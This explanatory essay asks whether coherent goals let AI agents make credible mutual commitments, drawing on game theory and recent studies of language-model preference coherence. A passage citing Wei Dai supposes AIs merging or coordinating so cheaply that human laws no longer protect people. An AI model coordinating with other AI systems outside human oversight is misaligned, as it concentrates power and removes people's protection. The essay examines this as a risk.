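# Does Internal Coherence Make Artificial Agents Better at Credible Mutual Commitment?

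## Why might coherent agents find it cheaper to bind themselves to one another?

A credible commitment is a restriction on one's own future conduct that another party has good reason to believe will hold. People make such commitments with contracts, deposits and public vows, and economists have studied since the 1950s why some work and others fail. Artificial agents, meaning software systems that pursue goals with some independence, also need to make their commitments credible when they deal with one another. Some writers on the future of AI expect these agents to do so more easily than people, partly because an artificial agent could have a single, consistent set of goals, while the goals of a person or a company are usually muddled. Having such a consistent set of goals is loosely called coherence.

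### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard small model of the problem is a game between two players, Row and Column. Each chooses once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row therefore does better by defecting whatever Column does, and the same holds for Column. So both defect and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other over many rounds would not get them 3 either, since 5 and 0 average only 2.5.

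In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also gives a more everyday version. Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one, each would prefer the other's, and each must decide whether to hand over their cap or keep it. Each does better by keeping it whatever the other does, so the swap they both want does not happen.

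Flood and Dresher wanted to know whether players would arrive at what is now called a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player would gain by changing only its own. For example, where everyone else drives on the right, no driver gains by switching to the left. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though both players would do better if they both cooperated.

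This argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs, so two perfectly coherent players still defect for the reasons above. A confused pair might even reach a better outcome by mistake. If coherence helps here, it must therefore help through commitment.

### What a commitment would change

Suppose Row could bind itself to cooperate no matter what, and could prove it. Column would then get 3 by cooperating or 5 by defecting, so it would defect and leave Row with nothing. Row would be better off with no power to commit at all. Row needs a conditional commitment to cooperate if Column does and defect otherwise.

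In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) analyzed a game with the same structure. When the players move in turn, only the second player, Row, needs to make an enforceable promise. Column moves first, knows that Row will answer cooperation with cooperation, and so chooses between payoffs of 3 and 1. When they move at the same time, both must be able to make enforceable promises.

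A fine is one way to enforce commitments. If a third party takes 3 points from anyone who defects, defecting against a cooperator brings 2 points, less than the 3 from cooperating, and defecting against a defector brings −2, less than the 0 from cooperating. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the other player does, and any fine above 2 would have the same effect. Neither player ends up paying the fine, but somebody still has to draft the rule, hold the money and check who did what. Each player gains 2 points by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so if the arrangement takes more than 2 points from each of them, it is not worth having and they will keep defecting.

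A *promise*, in Schelling's usage, is a commitment made to the other party in a bargain, and the parties need one "whenever an agreement leaves any incentive to cheat". Loans are an everyday example. Schelling points out that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. This right helps a corporation borrow money because lenders can hold it to its promise to repay. A *threat* is a commitment to do something harmful if the other party does not comply, often something that would also hurt the threatener, such as a long strike over a few cents an hour. According to *credible commitments*, a text from the University of California, San Diego, threats leave their maker worse off when they fail, and promises do so when they succeed. In the turn-taking game, Row's promise has succeeded once Column has cooperated, and Row then loses 2 points by keeping it.

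*Cheap talk* is a statement that costs nothing to make and binds nobody, like a house buyer's "that is my final offer". A *commitment device* makes a commitment hold by removing an option or attaching a penalty to it. In Schelling's example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party to pay no more than $16,000 or else forfeit $5,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000 in all, so a seller who can see the bet has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. Collins's *Strategic moves and commitment* gives two conditions for such a move: the other side can observe it, and the mover cannot reverse it. Schelling's bet may not fully meet the second condition, since the seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer.

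In a *mutual commitment*, two or more parties each bind themselves, usually on condition that the others do too. A buyer and a seller do this when they sign a contract that binds neither until both have signed. Schelling describes a version that needs no court. Two donors each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, but each is tempted to let the other pay first and then keep his own million. If they split their gifts into many small payments and take turns, neither risks more than one instalment.

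All these devices are makeshift, and Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way of making commitments. He imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely and everyone knows it. Some writers hope, roughly, that artificial agents could come closer to living in that society.

### Where the claim comes from

In *trade or merge?*, a 2008 message to a mailing list about advanced AI, Wei Dai compared AIs with corporations. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, but then they bear the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing deals because each side hides information. If they merge instead, they avoid some of these costs but add agency costs, the losses that arise when employees and managers pursue interests other than the owners'. Dai suggested that two AIs could merge without agency costs by building a third AI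 to pursue a weighted average of their utility functions, which score outcomes by how much each AI wants them. The two would have to check the new AI once, during its construction. Dai thought this "much easier" than verifying what code an existing AI is running, and concluded that a whole society of AIs might merge into one.

The general form of the claim appeared in Dai's 2019 post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. Dai wrote that AIs would probably coordinate "at lower cost and greater scale" than humans can, for example by merging into coherent unified agents. If so, AIs would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and humans could not rely on those laws for protection. Dai was still worried in November 2025, when *problems I’ve tried to legibilize* listed high coordination ability among AIs as a source of concentrated power.

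A sequel, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), relies on a different mechanism. Copies of one AI would share the same values, so they could ask each other for private information and get honest answers. In the discussion below that post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that some coordination problems have nothing to do with values. In Shah's experience, a large company's plan was too big and complicated for any one employee to understand, and well-meaning copies would still have to communicate their plans. The mechanism also depends little on coherence, because copies of an incoherent agent would still share its values, while two perfectly coherent agents may want opposite things.

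In February 2023, a contributor to the forum LessWrong asked *why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*. The contributor found it increasingly plausible that AIs would have no explicit utility functions, in which case proposing to merge AIs' utility functions is not much better than proposing to merge people's. Reading each other's source code sounded to the contributor like people coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. The contributor also rejected similar training as an answer, since humans are even more alike. Running a copy of the other AI to see what it does would require a secure test environment, which the contributor thought AIs would find as hard to build as people do.

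Dai gave two replies. The first is that AIs that improve themselves will probably end up with a utility function or some other stable, explicit record of their values, because it protects them from drift and manipulation and makes coordination easier. The second is that even without such a record, AIs could negotiate and jointly build successors whose values are a compromise. The first reply is a forecast about systems that do not yet exist. The second is a stronger argument that AIs will coordinate easily, but it doesn't show that coherence helps. Agents without coherent goals could also build a successor together, provided they could agree on it and check it.

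Economists expect something similar for different reasons. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist partly because using the market is costly, and *The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues that software which automates search, contracting, monitoring, settlement and verification will shift the boundary between firm and market. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports speculation about a "Coasean Singularity", a dramatic fall in transaction costs once AI agents do the transacting, and identifies the lack of credible commitment as an obstacle. In these arguments, any competent software would bring the savings, whether or not it was coherent.

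### Four costs, and what coherence might do to each

Dai's list of trading costs partly overlaps with the economists' lists. For commitments, it helps to distinguish four costs: agreeing on terms, binding oneself, showing the other party that the restriction holds, and carrying out the terms.

Agreeing on terms requires no haggling in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where only one bargain is worth discussing. Most real deals have a range of outcomes that both sides prefer to no deal, and the parties can haggle over that range indefinitely. An agent with a consistent ranking of outcomes can say which terms it would accept, and it will not prefer A to B, B to C and then C to A during the negotiations. But it may still misstate those terms. In Dai's example, a seller offers to charge each buyer a penny less than the buyer says the product is worth. Every buyer names a low figure, and coherent buyers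 have at least as much reason to do so as the rest.

Binding oneself means giving something up, such as a deposit or the freedom to respond to news. Coherence looks most useful when the danger is that an agent will change its mind. An agent that expects its preferences to change needs a strong constraint, while one with stable preferences could manage with a weaker one. The temptation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is different because Row wants the 5 points from beginning to end, so the agent may need outside help to resist it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends keeping records of each agent's past conduct and using "agent commitment devices" such as smart contracts, which are programs that execute an agreement's terms automatically. Incoherent agents can use these tools too, and the records work only if agents cannot return under new identities.

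An agent must also **show the other party that the restriction holds**. Schelling calls a commitment device a needless surrender of flexibility unless the other side can see and understand it. A single consistent goal might make an agent easier to read, since an observer who knew the goal could infer much of its behaviour. The observer still has to learn the goal, which is the difficulty behind the comparison with MRI scans. Dai's 2008 argument avoided this problem by having both parties watch the new AI being built, so joint construction made verification easier at least as much as the new AI's coherence did.

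The burden of **carrying out the terms** includes the 2 points that Row forgoes, the work of performing, and the work of checking. Schelling notes that fulfilment often cannot be observed. Nobody can see how a bribed voter marked a secret ballot, for example, so the briber may have to pay based on the election result. Coherence might reduce the need for checking if an agent without conflicting aims neglects its undertakings less often, though it does not make hidden acts easier to observe. That need is the agency cost that Dai expected AIs to escape.

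### The claim in a form that evidence could count against

Ways of committing should be compared by the cost of reaching a given level of credibility, because cheap talk is free and would always look best on cost alone. The Prisoner's Dilemma gives a way to measure this. Let Column move first, and let *p* be the probability, on good evidence, that Row will keep a promise to answer cooperation with cooperation. Column expects 3*p* from cooperating and gets 1 from defecting, so it cooperates when *p* is above one third, and its expected gain is 3*p* − 1. The gain is 1.7 points at *p* = 0.9 and half a point at *p* = 0.5. If Column's share of the arrangement costs 1 point, Column should accept at *p* = 0.9 and refuse at *p* = 0.5.

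The claim is that if two pairs of agents differ only in coherence, the more coherent pair can reach the same *p* with a lower total across the four costs. The total matters because an agent that spends less on locks may spend more on proving that it needs none. The two pairs must be equally capable, equally open to inspection, equally similar in their values, and served by the same courts or smart contracts. Openness to inspection, shared values and outside enforcement can each lower the costs of commitment independently of coherence, and the arguments of 2008, 2019 and 2023 rely on all three.

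## What is internal coherence, and how much of it do language models have?

Comparing pairs of agents that differ only in coherence requires a definition of coherence. Writers on AI use the word for at least six properties. An agent can have some without the others, and most published measurements cover only one or two.

### Six properties under one name

A software agent that buys fruit for a chain of shops has *preference coherence* if its choices fit one consistent ranking. The ranking is complete, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. It is transitive, so an agent that prefers apples to pears and pears to quinces also prefers apples to quinces. It also satisfies independence, so an agent that prefers apples to pears also prefers a coin flip between apples and plums to one between pears and plums, because the plums are the same in both.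 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent meets these conditions, plus a technical one called continuity, if and only if it chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility, which means giving each outcome a score, weighting the scores by probability and picking the action with the highest total.

*Time consistency* means ranking the same future options in the same way now and later. Suppose the buyer divides the value of any payment by one plus the number of months until it arrives. In January it compares $100 in June with $150 in July. These are worth 100/6 = 16.7 and 150/7 = 21.4 to it, so it prefers to wait for July. In June, the payments are worth 100 and 150/2 = 75, so it takes the $100. Economists call this way of discounting hyperbolic. An exponential discounter reduces a payment's value by the same fraction for each month of delay, so its ranking never changes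 as the dates get closer.

The buyer has *plan consistency* if it does what it privately planned, such as stopping at $500 in an auction after deciding beforehand to stop there. It has *promise consistency* if it does what it told others it would do, such as buying the hundred crates it promised a grower.

A system has *run-to-run consistency* if it and its copies behave alike each time they meet the same situation. Language models usually pick each piece of text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce two different orders for fruit. Finally, an agent has *unity* if it has no internal parts with separate goals and a say in the decision. A buyer lacks unity if a cost-cutting module and a quality module inside it vote on each purchase.

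An agent can easily have one of these properties without the others. A buyer that promises every grower a sale while intending to take only the cheapest offer has plan consistency but no promise consistency. A program that always picks apples over pears, pears over quinces and quinces over apples does the same thing in every run, yet no ranking fits its choices. A buyer that tosses a coin between two equally good growers has a consistent ranking, even though its orders vary from day to day. The hyperbolic discounter has a complete and transitive ranking at every moment, but that ranking changes over time. The buyer with two modules can have a consistent ranking if a fixed formula weighs cost against quality.

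The other party to a commitment cares directly about promise consistency. The remaining five properties matter to that party only to the extent that they make promises easier to keep, check or agree on.

### What incoherence can cost

The usual argument against cyclical preferences is the *money pump*, a series of trades that each look good to the agent but together leave it poorer. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page by the research group AI Impacts, gives an example with fruit. An agent prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. It starts with an apple and a dollar, and will pay 5 cents to swap any fruit for one it likes better. It swaps the apple for a quince, the quince for a pear, and the pear for an apple, which leaves it with the fruit it started with and 85 cents. After twenty swaps it has no money and a pear,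 which it likes less than the original apple.

Such an agent is also awkward to contract with, because whichever fruit it has agreed to take, it would pay to take one of the others instead.

Violations of completeness are harder to exploit. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose an agent prefers neither. If it is indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg will make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference, it has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, which completeness forbids.

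Suppose the agent owns the egg and a dollar, and someone offers it the album in exchange for both. It may accept, since it has no preference between the album and the egg plus a dollar. If it is then offered the egg alone in exchange for the album, it may accept that too. It would then have lost a dollar for nothing, even if it knew from the start which offers were coming. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a pump of this kind in 1997.

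Thornley points out that the agent doesn't have to make the second trade. It can follow a policy of never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. After trading the egg and the dollar for the album, it refuses to trade the album for the egg alone. This policy never requires it to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can think ahead. But the agent must remember the policy and stick to it, so it relies on plan consistency to avoid a loss that complete preferences would also have prevented.

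### Do competent agents have to become coherent?

Many writers on AI risk have argued that sufficiently advanced agents will maximize expected utility. In Thornley's reconstruction, the argument has two premises. The first is that there are theorems showing that any agent that does not maximize expected utility is liable to pursue *dominated* strategies, which are worse in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The second is that sufficiently advanced agents will not pursue such strategies. Thornley traces the first premise to a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro.

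Thornley replies that no such theorems exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links the conditions on preferences to expected utility and does not involve losses. "Dutch book" arguments show that an agent can lose money for certain, but they constrain its beliefs about probabilities, not its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money pumps are arguments with their own assumptions. In the most careful set, from a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson assumes completeness when he argues for the other conditions. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the disputed claim more precisely and proves it false in general.

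Thornley's reply shows that an agent can have gaps in its ranking without being exploitable, although the fruit trader still loses a dollar. An incomplete ranking is therefore not necessarily a defect that competence will remove. For commitment, gaps probably matter most when agents are agreeing on terms. An agent with a gap between two contracts may be unable to name the price at which it would switch.

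A looser version of the argument relies on training and competition. *Agency and Coherence*, a forum post on what makes something an agent, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on a system that trades five apples for an item, the item for two oranges, and the oranges for four apples, ending up one apple short. Training that removes such losses one at a time makes the system more coherent overall, even if no part of it enforces coherence. The post adds that coherent agents will seek out and exploit incoherent ones, so the pressure to be coherent grows once there are a few coherent agents.

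But coherence may slow an agent down. A commenter on the post compares an agent that never errs and takes 1 unit of time per step with one that errs on 1% of steps and takes 0.99 units per step. The faster agent has a just over 50% chance of completing 68 steps without an error (0.99^68 ≈ 0.505), so it will usually finish first on tasks up to that length.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts lists four conditions that must hold before the risk of losses from inconsistent preferences makes an agent more coherent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely losses must be big enough to bother with, the agent must want to become coherent because of them, and it must be able to alter its own preferences. She concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, but that it may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant".

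A deeper difficulty, which Grace credits to Rohin Shah, is that any behaviour fits some utility function. The fruit trader's twenty swaps maximize a function that scores that sequence of swaps highest. A robot that lies on the floor twitching maximizes a function that values those twitches. So to call an agent incoherent, we have to assume something about what it cares about, for example that the trader wants fruit and money and takes no pleasure in swapping. Every measurement of coherence rests on such an assumption, usually in the form of a fixed list of outcomes.

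### Fewer cycles in larger models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which one each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. They then fitted a model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ². To compare *x* with *y*, the model divides the gap between their averages by their combined spread:

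$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The probability of choosing *x* is then Φ(*z*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a kayak has an average utility of 1, a horse has an average utility of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the kayak about 84% of the time.

In the largest models, the chance that preferences among three randomly drawn outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1%. Random choices would produce cycles a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three options are cycles. A single utility function also predicted larger models' choices better, and the values these models gave to gambles were closer to the average utility of the prizes.

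The evidence on completeness is weaker. When asked to choose between a car and $3,000, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as indifference, which the format gave the model no other way to express, and their utility functions fit better when they treat it as a 50–50 choice. That is plausible, but an agent with a preferential gap could behave the same way. Distinguishing the two would require adding only a few dollars to the $3,000, and the increase to $10,000 is too large for that.

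Larger models may be less time-consistent. In the same study, models chose between $1,000 now and various sums 1 to 60 months later. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly, and the hyperbolic fit improved as models got larger. If these models discount in the same way from every starting date, their preferences will reverse as a payment comes near, like those of the fruit buyer in June. The experiment did not test this, because every choice had the same starting date. It also left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

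Several studies repeat the basic finding on newer models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utility functions fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94.4% of the rest on average. The seven models included DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and the choices concerned religions, animals, countries and policies. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores from 0.957 for a small Qwen model to a perfect 1.000 for OpenAI's frontier models. It also reports that most of the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, leaned towards whichever of two nearly identical options came first.

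Independence gets less attention. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes a test that mixes the same third gamble into both options and counts a violation if the model's choice flips. The prompt tells the model to act as a money-maximizer, which makes the gambles easy to construct. But the result reflects how well the model can play a coherent agent, which may not match how it chooses when nobody gives it a goal.

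Language models look less coherent under stricter tests. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If it has one ranking and its deviations are random noise of the usual kind, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 55% of the time, there is no cycle, because it still chooses A more often than not, but noise alone probably doesn't explain the result. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant numbers of these violations in every model and dataset it examined, and a single ranking with independent noise could not account for them in any case. The paper's preferred explanation is that one model contains several rankings, which would count against unity.

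The most recent of these studies, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026), tested how five models chose between moral principles in short stories. Each model was tested at six levels of severity and with two orders of presentation, making sixty sets of choices in all. The choices fitted a single ranking in 36 sets, but the model also chose decisively in only 8 of these, giving the favoured option a probability of at least 90%. Only GPT-5.2 did well on this test. The study found little evidence that the models were drawing on several rankings, so the question of unity remains open. By December 2026, the newest models tested in these studies, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, already had stronger successors.

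### Ladders

A utility function that fits a fixed list of outcomes might not fit new ones. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this by making better and worse versions of the outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues' list. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. A model that prefers the improved A to A, A to B, and B to the improved A has cyclic preferences, which could not be detected using the original list alone.

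The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 turn each outcome into a "ladder" of seven rungs that differed in only one property, such as the quality of a generator, with the original outcome in the middle. People checked the ladders, and GPT-5.5 then had to recover the intended order. A hundred ladders remained after these checks. Each tested model chose between each rung and each of 30 unrelated statements 20 times, with the order of the two options swapped half the time. This produced 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose each of a ladder's seven rungs over one statement. A curve passes the test of *strict monotonicity* if it never falls from the lowest rung to the highest.

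The table gives the share of curves that passed for models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without "reasoning", where the model writes out intermediate steps before answering.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
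| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Size did not predict coherence in the GPT-5.4 family, where Mini was more coherent than the full model in both modes. Reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models much more coherent, but it made little difference to Opus and Nemotron, and GLM was less coherent with it.

The models compared rungs of the same ladder well. GPT-5.4 with reasoning on chose the better of two rungs 99.4% of the time, but it did worse when comparing rungs with statements from outside the ladder. Results also varied by subject. With reasoning on, models passed 89% of the time on ladders about life and species and 39% of the time on those about personal freedom. These two figures are uncertain because only four ladders covered the first subject and three the second.

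Strict monotonicity is a harsh test of small dips but a lenient test of flat curves. A curve has six steps, and a single dip from 100% to 95% is enough to fail it, even though the model still nearly always chooses the ladder's statement. If GPT-5.4's steps failed independently, a pass rate of 58.6% would mean that about one step in twelve went wrong. A completely flat curve passes, and Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves, so it may lead partly because its choices barely respond to the rungs. Such choices need not be incoherent, since even a poor generator can be better than a disaster, but they make the ranking of models less informative than it looks. Ajayi and colleagues also concede that some neighbouring rungs may be too similar for a model to distinguish.

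### Errors that change from run to run

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model that gets a task wrong goes wrong in the same way each time. They split the model's error into squared bias, which comes from being wrong on average, and variance, which comes from giving different answers in different runs. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error.

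Suppose the right answer is 10, and a model answers 11 in half its runs and 13 in the other half. Its average answer is 12, so its squared bias is 4. Each answer is 1 away from that average, so its variance is 1. Its total error is 5, and its error-incoherence is 1/5, or 20%. A second model answers 9 half the time and 11 the other half. It has no bias and a variance of 1, so its error-incoherence is 100%, although its total error is a fifth of the first model's.

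The researchers collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, mostly on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions also take more reasoning, so they compared long and short attempts at the same question. Errors were more incoherent in the longer attempts, though accuracy was about the same.

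In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with model size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. If the first model in the example above averaged four answers, its variance would drop to 0.25 and its error-incoherence to about 6%. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is impractical for actions in the world, which an agent can rarely undo and retry.

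RobertM sharply criticized the paper in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objecting that its measure has little to do with what people normally mean by coherence. If a model had a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth, nearly all of its tiny error would count as incoherent, even though the model might pursue a harmful goal very competently. The measure would also rate a broken program as perfectly coherent if it gave the same answer to every question. RobertM also thought that most of the experiments showed coherence staying level or improving with size.

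Two of the paper's authors replied in the discussion. One accepted that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The other apologized for a hasty blog post but defended the paper, saying that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors less incoherent. The current version replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence", and its revised summary stresses that the measure concerns the type of error, not how often errors occur.

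*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of long and short attempts. It suggests that a short chain of reasoning may plausibly support only one or two of the answers to a given question, while a long chain can support nearly any of them. The correlation would then come from the questions, whichever model answered them, and would not show that long reasoning makes models erratic. A third post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the finding but argues that it groups together failures with different causes and remedies.

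RobertM's objection seems right about the word "coherence", but the measure is still useful for assessing commitment, alongside the total error. A partner first wants to know how often an agent fails to do what it committed to. It then matters whether the failures are systematic, because the partner can foresee systematic failures and allow for them in the price.

### How the three results fit together

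Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence grows with scale, Ajayi and colleagues found that it does not, and Hägele and colleagues found mixed results. These findings do not directly contradict each other, because the three studies measured different things.

Mazeika and colleagues averaged each choice over many trials before they looked for cycles, which removes most of the run-to-run variation that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure. A model that prefers a kayak to a horse in seven runs out of ten counts as preferring the kayak, and the other three runs don't show up in the ranking. Hägele and colleagues also needed tasks with a right answer, because bias is the distance from that answer, and a choice between a kayak and a horse doesn't have one.

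The first two studies differ mostly in how far apart their options are. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 tend to be far apart, and a model has little trouble ranking an asteroid impact, a kayak and a pay rise. Neighbouring rungs of a ladder are close together by design. A ladder can also fail because of a small dip that creates no cycle. So a single model could rank the 500 outcomes with almost no cycles, be inconsistent about neighbouring rungs, and give a different wrong answer each time it fails a hard physics problem.

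Reasoning seems to help coherence in one study and hurt it in another because the studies made different comparisons. Ajayi and colleagues switched reasoning on or off, while Hägele and colleagues mainly compared attempts that happened to run long with shorter ones. When Hägele and colleagues instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which agrees with most of the results on ladders.

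### From stated preferences to conduct

None of these results shows that a model acts on the preferences it states. Mazeika and colleagues began to test this by asking open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many paintings, but the models still named a different option almost 40% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also reports a gap between models' utilities and their behaviour, in the same models whose choices a single ranking predicted well.

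*Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (Mooney, Woldense et al., 2025) studies the gap in conversation, using a method called latent profiling. The researchers gave agents personas and surveyed each one alone about its view of a topic and its openness to persuasion. They then paired the agents to discuss the topic, and another model scored their agreement from 1 to 5. The nine open models had at most 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

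Agents generally agreed less when their views differed more, much as people do. In one of the larger models, average agreement fell from 3.76 for pairs with identical views to 1.90 for pairs with opposite views. But each of the four closer tests was passed by at most one of the nine models. Two agents that both liked something scored 4.8 for agreement, while two that both disliked it scored only 2.6. Telling agents to take a firm stance raised agreement even between opponents, by 0.20 points, when it should have lowered it.

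Mooney and colleagues based their expectations on theories of human psychology, so some of these failures may only show that the agents are unlike people. An agent can have a consistent ranking and still not bond with others over a shared dislike. The excess agreement is more worrying for commitment. If an agent tends to agree with its partner whatever its own survey answers were, its "yes" to a proposed deal is poor evidence that it wants the deal, and even poorer evidence that it will carry it out. Experiments on broken promises directly test whether agents do what they agreed to do.

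## Does a coherent agent have a reason to keep its word?

An agent could pass every test of preference coherence and still break its promises. There is even an argument that coherence guarantees that it will. In the turn-taking Prisoner's Dilemma, once Column has cooperated, Row gains 2 points by breaking its promise. If Row always maximizes a fixed utility function that counts only these points, it will do so. Column can work this out in advance, so it defects and both get 1 point.

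### Working backwards from the last move

Game theorists call Column's reasoning *backward induction*. Column starts with the last move, works out what Row will do there, and treats that as settled when choosing its own move.

In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten used the same idea to separate believable strategies from unbelievable ones. A set of strategies is *subgame perfect* if it is a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points the players never reach if they follow it.

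Suppose a shop threatens a price war if a rival opens next door. If the rival stays away, the shop makes 10 and the rival 0. If the rival opens, a price war leaves the shop with 2 and the rival with −2, while sharing the market gives the shop 5 and the rival 4. There is a Nash equilibrium in which the rival stays away because the shop would fight. The rival would lose 2 by opening, and the shop loses nothing by making a threat it never has to carry out. But the equilibrium is not subgame perfect. Once the rival has opened, the shop does better by sharing the market, so a rival who sees this will open.

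Repeating a game doesn't help if everyone knows when it will end. In a game of a hundred rounds, like Flood and Dresher's, two maximizers who expected each other to maximize would defect in round 100, since they would have no future dealings to protect. They would then defect in round 99 too, since nothing they did in it could affect round 100, and so on back to the first round.

The result changes when the players don't know which round will be the last. Suppose other players cooperate with Row only if it has never broken a promise. Breaking one gains Row 2 points now but loses it 2 points in every later round. If there is always at least a 50% chance of another round, Row can expect at least one more on average, so it does no worse by keeping its word. A coherent agent can therefore have a good reason to keep a promise, but that reason depends on future business. It disappears when the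 agent can cheat in secret or is about to leave the market.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a case in which the two parties won't deal with each other again. Parfit's car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and the only other driver is a stranger. Parfit offers him a large reward for a lift, but can pay it only once he is home. Parfit is "never self-denying", which means he never does what he believes will be worse for him, so he knows he won't pay. He is also a hopeless liar, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. The stranger can tell that he won't pay, and leaves him there for the night.

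Deciding to keep his promise would get Parfit home, but he says he cannot decide to do something that he knows he will not do.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a harsher version with numbers. The hitchhiker will die without a lift, a loss equivalent to $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 on arrival and detects lies with 99% accuracy. If she is equally accurate about honest and dishonest hitchhikers, their prospects are as follows.

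| | She judges correctly (99%) | She judges wrongly (1%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hitchhiker would pay** | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
| **Hitchhiker would not pay** | −$1,000,000 | $0 | −$990,000 |

Being the kind of agent that pays is worth $979,010 here. Because so much is at stake, the honest hitchhiker would do better even with a much less perceptive driver, as long as the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

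The dishonest hitchhiker's preferences are coherent. In both the desert and the city, he prefers a free ride to a paid ride and a paid ride to no ride. His preferences are therefore also consistent over time, but this doesn't help him.

### A million dollars for an intention

A promise is easier to believe if the speaker sincerely intends to keep it. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Gregory Kavka (1983) asked whether a rational agent can always form such an intention. In his example, a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who intends at midnight to drink a vial of toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the billionaire pays the next morning. The winner can then change their mind about drinking the toxin and keep the money.

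Most people would gladly drink the toxin and be ill for a day if that were what earned them the million dollars. But by the afternoon the money is either in the bank or not, and drinking can't change that. Someone who foresees at midnight that they will have no reason to drink does not really intend to drink.

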